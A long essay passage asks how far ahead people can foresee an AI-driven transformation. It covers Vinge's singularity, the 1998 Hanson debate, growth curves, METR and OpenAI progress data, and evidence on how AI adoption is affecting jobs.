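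Yudkowsky thus rejects the strong claim of the event horizon school but accepts that a superior mind's individual actions are unpredictable. People who knew what a superintelligence was trying to achieve could predict that it would probably succeed, but not how. LessWrong's *event horizon thesis* notes that predictions about "Friendly AI", meaning AI designed to be good for people, tend to take this form. Foresight then depends largely on whether the designers can choose the system's goals and know that they have succeeded.

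Predicting the winner is easier in chess than in life because the rules state the goal, whereas nobody knows the goals of a machine that somebody may build in 2040. Chess players' ratings also come from many earlier games, but the first superintelligence would have no record of running an economy. And the forecast works only when one side is clearly stronger. If two players are equally good, a spectator can only guess who will win, and he would do no better if several superintelligent systems with conflicting goals were competing.

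Some limits on what minds can achieve come from the problem itself, and people can work these out without being superintelligent. For example, noughts and crosses always ends in a draw between careful players, so even a superintelligence could not beat a careful child.

### The debate of 1998

The most thorough early examination of Vinge's claim took place in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on it. Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* reports that thirteen did, Vinge replied, and an open discussion followed by email for two weeks in September. *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted comments by eight of these people. Most of the critics found it plausible that machines could match human intelligence, unlike the audiences Vinge was used to. Their most common objection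 was to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

Hanson thought our view of the future would fade into a fog of possibilities, as it always has, rather than stop at a wall. He agreed that a wider variety of minds would probably appear within a century and might make the future somewhat harder to see. In a fog, nearby objects are clearer than distant ones and the largest shapes remain visible longest, and accuracy declined in roughly the same way in Tetlock's study.

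Vinge compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't think abstractly, whereas humans have language and can reason about almost anything that someone explains in enough detail. He added that people already know a good deal about minds from computer science, neuroscience and the study of animals, and that a group can often manage where one person's memory or attention is too limited. On this view, there may be no similar gap between humans and superhuman minds.

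Vinge admitted he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he said a view like Hanson's had become more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a superhuman mind whose conscious, deciding part was not much deeper than a person's but could draw on extraordinarily good intuition.

Hanson's reply is more convincing about whether people could understand a new technology than about whether they could foresee it. A physicist in 1890 could probably have understood Einstein's theory if handed the paper, but that doesn't mean he could have predicted it. Similarly, people might follow a superintelligence's explanation of a new technology without having foreseen it. Hanson's objection therefore doesn't refute Popper's argument about future knowledge, but that argument also applies to human discoveries, so it doesn't show that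 superintelligence is a special barrier to prediction.

Bostrom tried to predict what would happen after the singularity. He argued that people who build superintelligent systems can influence what those systems value, and that systems with very advanced technology could make the world fit those values. The world would then tend towards the state that contained the most of what the systems valued, which he called an attractor. Since only a few values are likely to be widespread among the most influential people when such systems appear, there may be only a few attractors, and a forecaster could give each a probability. If many independent systems were competing instead, forecasters might be able to use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour.

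This method replaces one hard forecast with another that may be easier, but it has weaknesses that Bostrom partly acknowledged. The builders might make a serious mistake and create a system with values nobody intended. Even if they avoided this, people might be unable to work out what kind of world would best satisfy a given value, or to imagine living in it. Forecasters would also have to predict who will build the first superintelligence and what they will want, neither of which has been decided yet.

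Bostrom's other objection was practical. If nothing can be known about the world after the singularity, nobody has any reason to prefer one way of approaching it to another. The objection shows that few people hold the strong claim of total unpredictability consistently, though the claim could be discouraging and still true. Vinge himself hoped for a "soft takeoff", in which the transition takes years, and feared a "hard" one that might be over in less than 100 hours. That preference makes sense only if he expected a soft takeoff to lead to better results.

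The belief that no one can predict events beyond a singularity can also affect people who will never build AI. Brand observed in 1999 that the mere prospect of a singularity led people to treat events a few decades away as unknowable and to admire haste. A 19-year-old who thought that every outcome after 2030 was equally likely, whatever she did, would have no career reason to begin a four-year degree in 2026. But the singularity is a metaphor, and she would need better evidence than that to justify giving up a degree.

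The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean unpredictable. He argued that people can make useful predictions if they know that some outcomes are more likely than others. Nobody could be sure before the 1996 American presidential election that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to claim that people can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

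He suggested starting with what is impossible. Under Einstein's special theory of relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them into the past, which is one reason to think that not even a superintelligence will send signals faster than light. In 1982, two groups of researchers used only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s to show that quantum mechanics rules out a machine that copies unknown quantum states. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology by reasoning about physics they already know.

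Nielsen's example of a limit on computation was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a short description of it. Researchers have proved that no ordinary computer can solve this problem efficiently in general. The time required grows so fast that even moderately large cases are impractical to solve, however intelligent the programmer.

Nielsen also questioned whether superhuman minds would shape everything that people care about. Humans are far more intelligent than bacteria, but both flourish because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superintelligent machines might pursue aims that leave much of human life alone, and that part would stay about as predictable as before. Vinge found this plausible, though he warned that lesser superhuman minds might remain in our part of the world. Two other participants questioned the idea of a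 single break. Max More expected slow-moving institutions to spread the change over years, and Alexander Chislenko preferred to speak of a horizon whose position depends on the observer.

Vinge softened his wording over time. In a 1995 interview with *Wired* (recorded in the Elon/Pew Predictions Database), he said that things beyond the singularity were "completely unknowable". In *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) reduced his position to two points: that people might plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued, and that the resulting progress would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He added that he enjoyed speculating about what would follow, usually after admitting he had no business doing so, and that he considered some scenarios more likely than others. By 2005 he was calling what lay beyond the singularity "intrinsically less knowable".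 Hanson's fog is compatible with both the 1998 and 2005 versions.

### What a prediction of the winner leaves out

The critics refute the claim that nobody can predict anything, but Vinge has a good reply. A chess spectator who knows that White will win still can't say which white pawns will be on the board at the end. Strong players sacrifice pieces when it helps them, and the better they play, the less likely a weak spectator is to foresee a sacrifice. If superhuman minds came to run much of the economy, most people would be more like the pawns than the players. They would care more about what happened to them along the way than about which side achieved its goals.

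The speed of light limits how quickly a bank in London can send a message to Sydney, but it has no bearing on whether the bank will employ accountants. Nielsen admitted that his physical and computational limits were arguably not very interesting, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions. Yampolskiy points out that a system can reach a given goal in infinitely many ways, most of which have side effects people would not want.

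If the 19-year-old knew that by 2045 a superintelligence would manage most of the economy with the goal of human welfare, she would have good reason to expect not to go hungry. She still wouldn't know whether anyone would pay her to prepare accounts, what her flat would be worth, or whether her mortgage would still exist. A system with that goal might keep human accountants because people like useful work, or replace them all and give everyone an income.

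This reply strongly supports the limited claim that superintelligence would make the details of daily life hard to foresee. But those details are hard to foresee even without superintelligence. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein predicted technology more accurately than its effects. Superintelligence could make those details much harder to foresee, but the chess argument doesn't establish how much harder.

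Hanson came to think that the dispute was really about timing. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, a message in the open discussion, he observed that most people accept that technology might produce superhuman AI and an unimaginable world given a billion years of development. Vinge's view was radical because he expected this within decades, with the main transformation taking only a few years. A horizon a billion years away would make no difference to someone who took out a mortgage in 2026, but one in 2035 would fall nine years into the loan.

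Even if nothing after a singularity could be predicted, that would limit her forecast only to the extent that she expected one to occur. Suppose, with invented figures, that she gives a singularity by 2051 a 30% chance, and that she has a 90% chance of paying off her mortgage if none occurs by then. If she accepts Vinge's strongest claim, she can say nothing about her instalments after a singularity. Her overall chance of paying off the loan is then at least 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%, and at most 93%, if she pays it off in every case in which a singularity occurs. This range is wide, but a lender or a cautious borrower could still use it.

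If she gave a singularity an 80% chance instead, the range would run from 18% to 98% and be almost useless. The result depends mainly on how likely she thinks a singularity is by 2051. Vinge wasn't certain there would be one either. In 1998 his second most likely scenario was that it would never happen, because people would fail to manage the complexity of large software, and in 2005 he said that it was "not at all a sure thing". No argument about the nature of intelligence can supply the probability, so a better estimate would have to come from evidence about how quickly AI is improving and whether AI's own contributions to research are speeding up that improvement.

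## Whether faster progress shortens the view ahead

Vinge expected foresight to end with a single event, the arrival of superhuman minds. It could also shrink gradually as progress speeds up, because each year would bring more change. A person who could once plan four years ahead might later manage only two, even without superhuman minds. How much foresight she would lose depends on whether progress speeds up once or keeps speeding up.

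### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

A quantity grows exponentially if its doubling time stays the same, so no point on its graph is special. A quantity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in any ten years, whether they begin in 1990 or 2030, and the graphs of the two decades have the same shape.

In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to the quantity itself, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next takes six, then three, then one and a half. However many of these we add, the total never exceeds 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. A quantity that starts at 1 reaches

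24 / (24 − t)

after t months. At t = 24 the formula would require dividing by zero, which makes that date a singularity in the mathematical sense.

| Months | Exponential, doubling every 12 months | Hyperbolic, first doubling in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 22.5 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 24 | 4 | infinite |

During the first year the two curves never differ by more than about 6%, so early data can hardly tell them apart.

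Some people read economic history as hyperbolic, with the growth rate itself rising over time. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Ajeya Cotra on Thinking Clearly in a Rapidly Changing World*, Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes how better technology has let the world support more people, who then have more ideas for improving technology. On this view, economic growth rose over thousands of years from perhaps 0.01% a year to 2%, and a naive extrapolation reaches infinity around 2050. Cotra adds that economists are generally sceptical. They mostly use data from the last hundred years, when growth looks roughly constant, and distrust the older figures. Which curve a forecaster chooses therefore depends partly on whether they start from the last century or the last 10,000 years.

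Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. Cotra expects physical limits to end the acceleration, if only because the speed of light limits how fast anyone can reach new resources. World population followed a hyperbolic trend that ended much sooner. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a curve, fitted to about two thousand years of population estimates, that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Population growth peaked later that decade at about 2% a year and has since fallen below 1%, mainly because people have had fewer children.

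Some steps in AI research take long enough that they would slow progress well before any physical limit did. In the 24-month example, the sixth doubling takes about 11 days, but the largest training runs last three to four months, according to outside estimates. Progress could stay on the curve only if each run brought many doublings at once. Discoveries may also become harder as researchers use up the easy ones. Better computers made chip engineers more productive for decades, yet Moore's law did not accelerate.

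### Counting foresight in doublings

Suppose a forecaster can trust a trend for four doublings. If the task time horizon doubles every seven months, as METR originally estimated, she can see 28 months ahead. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November 2026, she can see only about 14 months ahead, though she foresees the same amount of progress. Four doublings from METR's November figure of 27 hours give 432 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. AI would reach that level in spring 2029 at the slower pace and in early 2028 at the faster one.

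If the doubling time then stays at 3.6 months, she can still see 14 months ahead. Under hyperbolic growth, that distance would keep shrinking. In the 24-month example, the next four doublings take 22.5 months counted from the start, about 11 months counted from the end of the first doubling, and less than six counted from the end of the second.

The number four is only an illustration. METR's seven-month doubling trend lasted from 2019 to about 2024, or eight or nine doublings, but one example is too few to show how long such trends usually last.

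It is also debatable whether doublings are the right measure of how far ahead to trust a forecast. They work well when the main risk is misjudging the speed of growth. A forecaster whose growth rate is wrong by a fifth will be off by one doubling, or a factor of two, after five doublings, whether those take three years or 18 months. Counting doublings also makes sense if each one requires twice as much money or electricity as the last, because faster growth would then exhaust the supply sooner.

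Wars and new laws, however, don't become more frequent when AI improves faster. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that each year brings a 20% chance of such an event breaking the trend. The trend then has a 59% chance of surviving for 28 months and a 77% chance of surviving for 14.4 months. The forecaster could trust more doublings at the faster pace, so the period she could foresee would shrink by less than half.

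Records of technology costs suggest that faster progress shortens the view ahead at least in proportion to its speed. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the typical forecast error reached a factor of two after about two halvings of cost for technologies improving at the pace of solar panels, but after only about one and a half for those improving at the pace of transistors. Fast technologies therefore became hard to predict slightly sooner than their speed alone would explain. This compares different technologies, though, and a single technology that speeds up may behave differently.

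Faster progress can improve forecasts of when something will happen. Going from 27-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, about a month of full-time work, takes roughly 2.6 doublings, or 18 months at the slower pace and nine at the faster one. A forecast that is off by one doubling misses the date by seven months at the slower pace but only 3.6 at the faster one. Acceleration therefore makes it easier to predict when AI will reach a given milestone but harder to predict what it will be able to do on a given date. The 19-year-old mostly needs the second kind of forecast, because her degree would end in 2030 however fast AI improves.

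### Why a wall might always seem near

Sam Altman argued in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, although it is a single smooth curve. If a quantity doubles every year and stands at 1 today, it rose by slightly less than 1 over the past ten years and will rise by 1,023 over the next ten. On the same graph drawn in 2036, the years that looked steep from 2026 will look flat, and the years after 2036 will look steep. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had concluded years earlier in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that a singularity seen on such a curve keeps moving further ahead and never arrives.

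A steep growth curve is not evidence of a point beyond which people can't foresee changes. The same growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster can see as many months ahead in 2036 as she could in 2026.

But the argument assumes a constant doubling time. When the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, the line bends even on a logarithmic scale, and it does so from any viewpoint. The argument also doesn't apply to Vinge's wall, which he based on the kind of minds that would exist, not on the steepness of a curve. And even a view that never gets shorter can be too short. A student who can always see 14 months ahead can't see the end of a four-year degree when she starts it.

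### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organization Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Training a human researcher takes more than 20 years, but a company can run as many copies of a trained AI system as its chips allow. Total research effort could therefore grow far faster than the number of scientists ever has.

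Cotra goes further in the interview. She defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast. Since this includes progress in AI, the first such systems would soon help build others that make progress 100 times as fast, and so on up to some unknown limit. A thousand years of scientific progress might then fit into five or ten years. She also gives at least a 20% chance, perhaps 30%, that AI will stall and nothing radical will happen by 2070.

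If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does today, a four-year degree would span as much technical change as 40 years do now, and a 25-year mortgage as much as 250 years. If a forecaster can currently say something useful about technology ten years ahead, she could then do so only one year ahead. Her range would stay at one year if the pace then held steady, but Cotra's repeated speed-ups would keep shortening it.

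However, much of ordinary life would not speed up tenfold. Parliaments would still sit for years, and courts would still take months to let a bank repossess a flat. The 19-year-old could have almost no idea what software will do in 2035 and still know roughly how her country treats people who fall behind on a mortgage. Compression would also have to begin with AI speeding up AI research, and several companies published evidence about that in late 2026.

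### OpenAI's loss record

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should use it to compare their models.

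According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss, measured as log-perplexity, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual choice, a loss of 0.99 is equivalent to choosing the next piece of text from 2.7 equally likely options, and a loss of 0.76 to choosing from 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at values between 0.70 and 0.68.

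*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the loss record of 13 models, all tested on code from OpenAI's own software. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the range Pachocki named would take roughly three to four years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. A forecaster who extrapolated the old trend in January 2026 would have expected to wait years for changes that might now come in 2027.

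The loss did not fall very steadily before the break, though. It fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, roughly as much as the trend line falls over that whole period. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that the loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The pattern is closer to a drop, a long plateau and another drop than to a slow trend followed by a fast one.

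The plateau suggests a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, using computing power it had not yet used. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. If the loss had fallen evenly from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to 0.76 in late 2026, it would have fallen by about 0.04 a year, only twice the old rate. If this explanation is right, most of the acceleration is catching up and will fade.

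The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the set of test code is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o the company also changed how its models split text into pieces, which can alter the score.

Even a correct record of loss covers only part of AI progress, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among those with the same loss, capability rose about half as fast as it did among the best such models overall.

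Two broad indices of capability show no acceleration in 2026 to match the faster fall in OpenAI's loss, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the gap, researchers at METR hypothesize that models may differ in how much they gain from writing more before they answer. Until someone tests this, the faster fall in loss is weak evidence that AI's usefulness has also begun to rise seven times as fast.

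Forecasts of loss could in principle help people see further ahead. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which includes Anthropic's own loss curve, that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But such a forecast doesn't specify which abilities the model will have. Yudkowsky commented that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. An accountant who knew that loss would reach 0.70 next summer would still not know whether such a model could do her job.

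Pachocki also wrote that a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining, comparable to what AI has done in mathematics, could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027, though he gave no probability. Such a rush would begin the compression that Forethought describes, and people could not foresee changes nearly as far ahead.

His proposal for the industry might have the opposite effect. Companies would agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and would cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The date of the next advance would then depend partly on a public rule that outsiders could track. Much would still be uncertain, because companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning while they waited. If Ivanov's result also holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

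### One speed-up or many

If AI progress kept accelerating, people would be able to foresee less and less far ahead, so it matters whether the recent speed-ups build on each other. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page of comments begun in 2024) argues that they do not. OpenAI's progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If the second speed-up had built on the first, the leading models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, each company roughly doubled its pace only once, and Anthropic may have reached the gains from reinforcement learning later.

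This fits the single change of pace that Epoch AI found when reasoning models appeared. It implies that the distance ahead a forecaster can see has roughly halved and may now stay there. Anthropic's later speed-up could still have had a different cause, such as help from AI coding agents, and the index would look similar under either explanation.

An earlier argument for a one-off change now looks weaker. A comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that companies were quickly expanding reinforcement learning to the scale of pretraining, and that the old pace would return once they had caught up. The episode would then have brought the long-run trend forward by less than a year. But at a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI gains a year on the seven-month trend about every 13 months. *METR Time Horizons* dates the faster pace to 2024, so AI has already gained much more than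 a year.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

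In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Google had just released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks.

Both statements can be true if AI does a growing share of the research while the research gets harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The situation may also have changed between October and November. The October report is better evidence about foresight because it concerns a rate the company had measured over time, whereas Kavukcuoglu named a cause without saying how much faster progress had become. If the rate is steady, people can forecast as far ahead as before.

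More frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster progress. A company that releases a model every two weeks instead of every six months may only be dividing the same progress into smaller steps. Epoch AI allowed for this in its test by also drawing a line between successive record scores and comparing the curves day by day.

Cotra said in her interview that weekly or monthly AI news would be little help in judging whether the world was accelerating. She would look for several years of American economic growth at 3% or 3.5%, where economists had expected 2.5%, or for a company like Google doing the same work with half the staff.

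## From what AI can do to what changes in daily life

The signs Cotra would watch, economic growth and company staffing, are several steps removed from anything a benchmark measures. Premise 3 assumes that someone who correctly forecasts what AI can do will also know roughly what happens to people's jobs and incomes. This is true only if the steps in between are also predictable.

### The steps between a capability and a job

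A capable model has to become a product that people use before it can change daily life. Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. Use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This change to the product brought most users a capability that already existed.

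The product also has to save money after a firm has paid someone to check its work. Suppose a clerk earning $30 an hour needs ten hours for a month's invoices, and an AI product processes them for $50. If checking takes three hours, the firm pays $140 instead of $300. If the product makes so many mistakes that checking takes nine hours, the firm would pay $320 and has no financial reason to buy it. Checking costs more than the AI in both cases, so a good forecast of the AI's price would not be enough to predict whether the firm will buy it.

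A firm may gain little from a new machine until people reorganize their work. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economist Paul David described how American factory owners first used electric motors to turn the same long shafts that steam engines had driven. The large gains in productivity came in the 1920s, about 40 years after the first power stations opened. By then, many owners had given each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor.

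Law can delay a technology that already works. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's driverless taxis at about five years. An accounts office faces a similar limit where the law requires a qualified person to sign.

The effect on jobs depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. Suppose software halves the time it takes to prepare a set of accounts, and an accounting office lowers its prices. If clients order 50% more work, the office needs 0.5 × 1.5, or 75%, of the hours it needed before. If they order 2.5 times as much, it needs 125% and has to hire. The same software can therefore reduce the number of jobs in one occupation and increase it in another.

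Each step also makes the date of any change less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster's typical error is one year for when AI gains a skill, half a year for when a product follows, three years for when a particular firm buys it and four years for when the firm reorganizes its work. If the errors are independent, their variances add up to 1 + 0.25 + 9 + 16, or 26.25, and the typical error for the whole sequence is the square root of that, about 5.1 years. A forecaster who knew exactly when AI would gain the skill would still have a typical error of about 5.0 years.

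Economists disagree widely about how much current AI will raise productivity. Daron Acemoglu estimated that it would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points, or 7 to 19 times as much. Both estimates start from the share of tasks that AI can help with. They differ mainly in how many of those tasks firms could profitably hand over to AI, and how soon.

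### Why change might be slow enough to watch

Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning that progress would speed up without a sudden break. He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, have to wait for the results of experiments, and depend on slower people and companies to carry out its plans. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades but had only recently become more productive, as they redesigned their work around the technology.

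Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) develop this case more fully in *AI as Normal Technology*, where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect its transformative effects to take decades. Their later guide divides the process into four stages, in which developers improve the models, companies build products, users learn what the products are good for, and organizations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, and better models remove only some of them. They therefore say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis.

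Some of their evidence comes from a review of about 50 high-stakes uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because people find simple models easier to test and understand. Caution seems justified here. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

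If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a worker has less need to forecast AI's capabilities, because she can watch employers in her field adopt AI over many years. But slow change can still be unpredictable. They write that AI's social effects three to five years from now are "anyone's guess", even if the technology stops improving. Few observers expected so many people to adopt chatbots as companions, and many predicted AI manipulation of elections that had not happened by 2025. They point out that Kokotajlo's 2021 story about 2026 was strikingly accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged. Their argument therefore supports the part of premise 3 about people having enough notice, but undermines the claim that changes in people's lives follow from technical measures.

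### Why AI might spread faster than earlier technologies

Alexander accepts that diffusion is hard and asks how long it will take. He defines a "diffusion gap" that begins when AI could do 90% of office and professional jobs and ends when it actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that this gap will be shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it will be shorter than ten. He starts from the personal computer, which he estimates took about 20 years to go from being useful in most jobs to being used in them. AI has spread faster so far, and its developers' revenue has grown faster too. The forecasters surveyed for 2025 also underestimated that revenue growth.

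He expects a short gap mainly because AI could help install itself. A company that bought computers in the 1980s needed technicians, security specialists and staff training. Sufficiently capable AI could do all of that work, starting the day after the company signed a contract. This would shorten several steps at once, so a forecaster who was wrong about one delay would probably be wrong about the others in the same direction. Alexander considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a long gap.

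In the scenario he finds most likely, AI becomes capable enough in 2031 and automates more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, when the 19-year-old would be in her early thirties. He also expects AI to surpass the best human experts within about four years of reaching the 90% mark. Superhuman AI would then probably arrive before the earlier, less capable AI had finished spreading, which never happened with computers.

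AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, although the boldest determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors can put questions to a chatbot without a committee's approval, and the essay cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures measure different things, and each side has chosen the one that supports its case.

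Because firms compete, bold users of AI can affect employees at other firms. If one accounting firm in a town uses AI to halve its prices, the others may lose clients whether or not they adopt it. An employee at one of those other firms who watched only her own office would see the change late.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that AI's effects may well be gradual at first, but that this does not show AI will continue to behave like earlier technologies. According to a comment on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special set-up in 2025 or 2026. It is not yet clear whether this has happened. In August 2026, Cotra could not tell whether AI could organize a child's birthday party.

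### What the adoption figures show

How fast AI seems to have spread depends on what researchers count. The 2024 figures in the table come from a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite. The employee figures come from Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), and the business figures are Census Bureau survey results reported in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

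| Measure (United States) | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who used generative AI | August 2024 | 40% |
| Working hours in which people used it | August 2024 | 0.5% to 3.5% |
| Employees who use AI at work at least a few times a year | Third quarter of 2026 | 53% |
| Employees who use AI at work daily | Third quarter of 2026 | 16% |
| Businesses that use AI | Reported in December 2026 | about 25% |
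| Computing and publishing businesses that use AI | Reported in December 2026 | over 60% |

AI has reached people faster than the personal computer did. About 20% of American adults had adopted a computer three years after the first mass-market models, compared with 40% for generative AI after two. But a computer cost far more than a free chatbot account, and nearly four years after ChatGPT's release, almost half of employees still used AI at work less than a few times a year, if at all. Narayanan and Kapoor summarize the difference between access and use as "deployment is not diffusion". AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon.

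The share of businesses using AI is also lower than the share of workers employed at those businesses. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs* reports a Census Bureau study covering late 2025 and early 2026. About 18% of firms used AI, but they employed 32% of workers, because large firms were more likely to use it. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it mainly to help people with their tasks, and only 2% reported that it had led to job cuts.

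The investment bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. This is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The count is rough, since a company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway or not mention AI's part in others. It also leaves out people whom firms never hired. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman sees the clearest effects in marketing, graphic design, customer service and technology, and that young technology workers have been hit especially hard.

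Researchers have not settled how much of the fall in young workers' employment is due to AI. One American study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. A Danish study found a similar fall, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI. If AI were replacing these workers directly, the fall should have been larger at those firms.

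AI has also created work that no one would have predicted from benchmarks. Goldman estimates that building data centres has raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above its trend. This probably helps electricians, at least while construction continues, but few laid-off graphic designers can take these jobs.

The timing of layoffs caused by AI may depend on when the next recession comes. Goldman estimates that AI could displace one in 11 workers, but its economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically waited for recessions to make such layoffs (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). No large wave of layoffs came in 2026, and Goldman expects one more year in which companies hire few people and dismiss few (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*). If Briggs is right, even someone who could forecast AI's abilities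 perfectly would still have to predict the next recession to say when many people will lose their jobs to AI.

### How forecasts about occupations turned out

*The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne (2013), is the best-known forecast of this kind. It estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of computerization, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, first judged 70 occupations by hand. They then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702 occupations, based on nine features such as how much originality, negotiation or manual dexterity each one required. They were estimating what machines might become able to do, but their figure is often misread as a prediction of how many jobs would disappear.

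Many readers took the figure as a forecast of job losses, but American payrolls have so far grown, from about 136 million jobs in 2013 to about 159 million in 2025. The figure also depended on the method used. A 2016 study for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, looked at the tasks that individual workers did instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and put the share at high risk at 9%.

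Frey and Osborne's estimates of how likely occupations were to be automatable did not distinguish well between similar occupations. They gave accountants a probability of 94% and bookkeeping clerks 98%. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of accountants and auditors rose by about a fifth between 2012 and 2022, while the number of bookkeeping clerks fell by about 5%. A student could not have predicted from these probabilities that one occupation would grow and the other would shrink.

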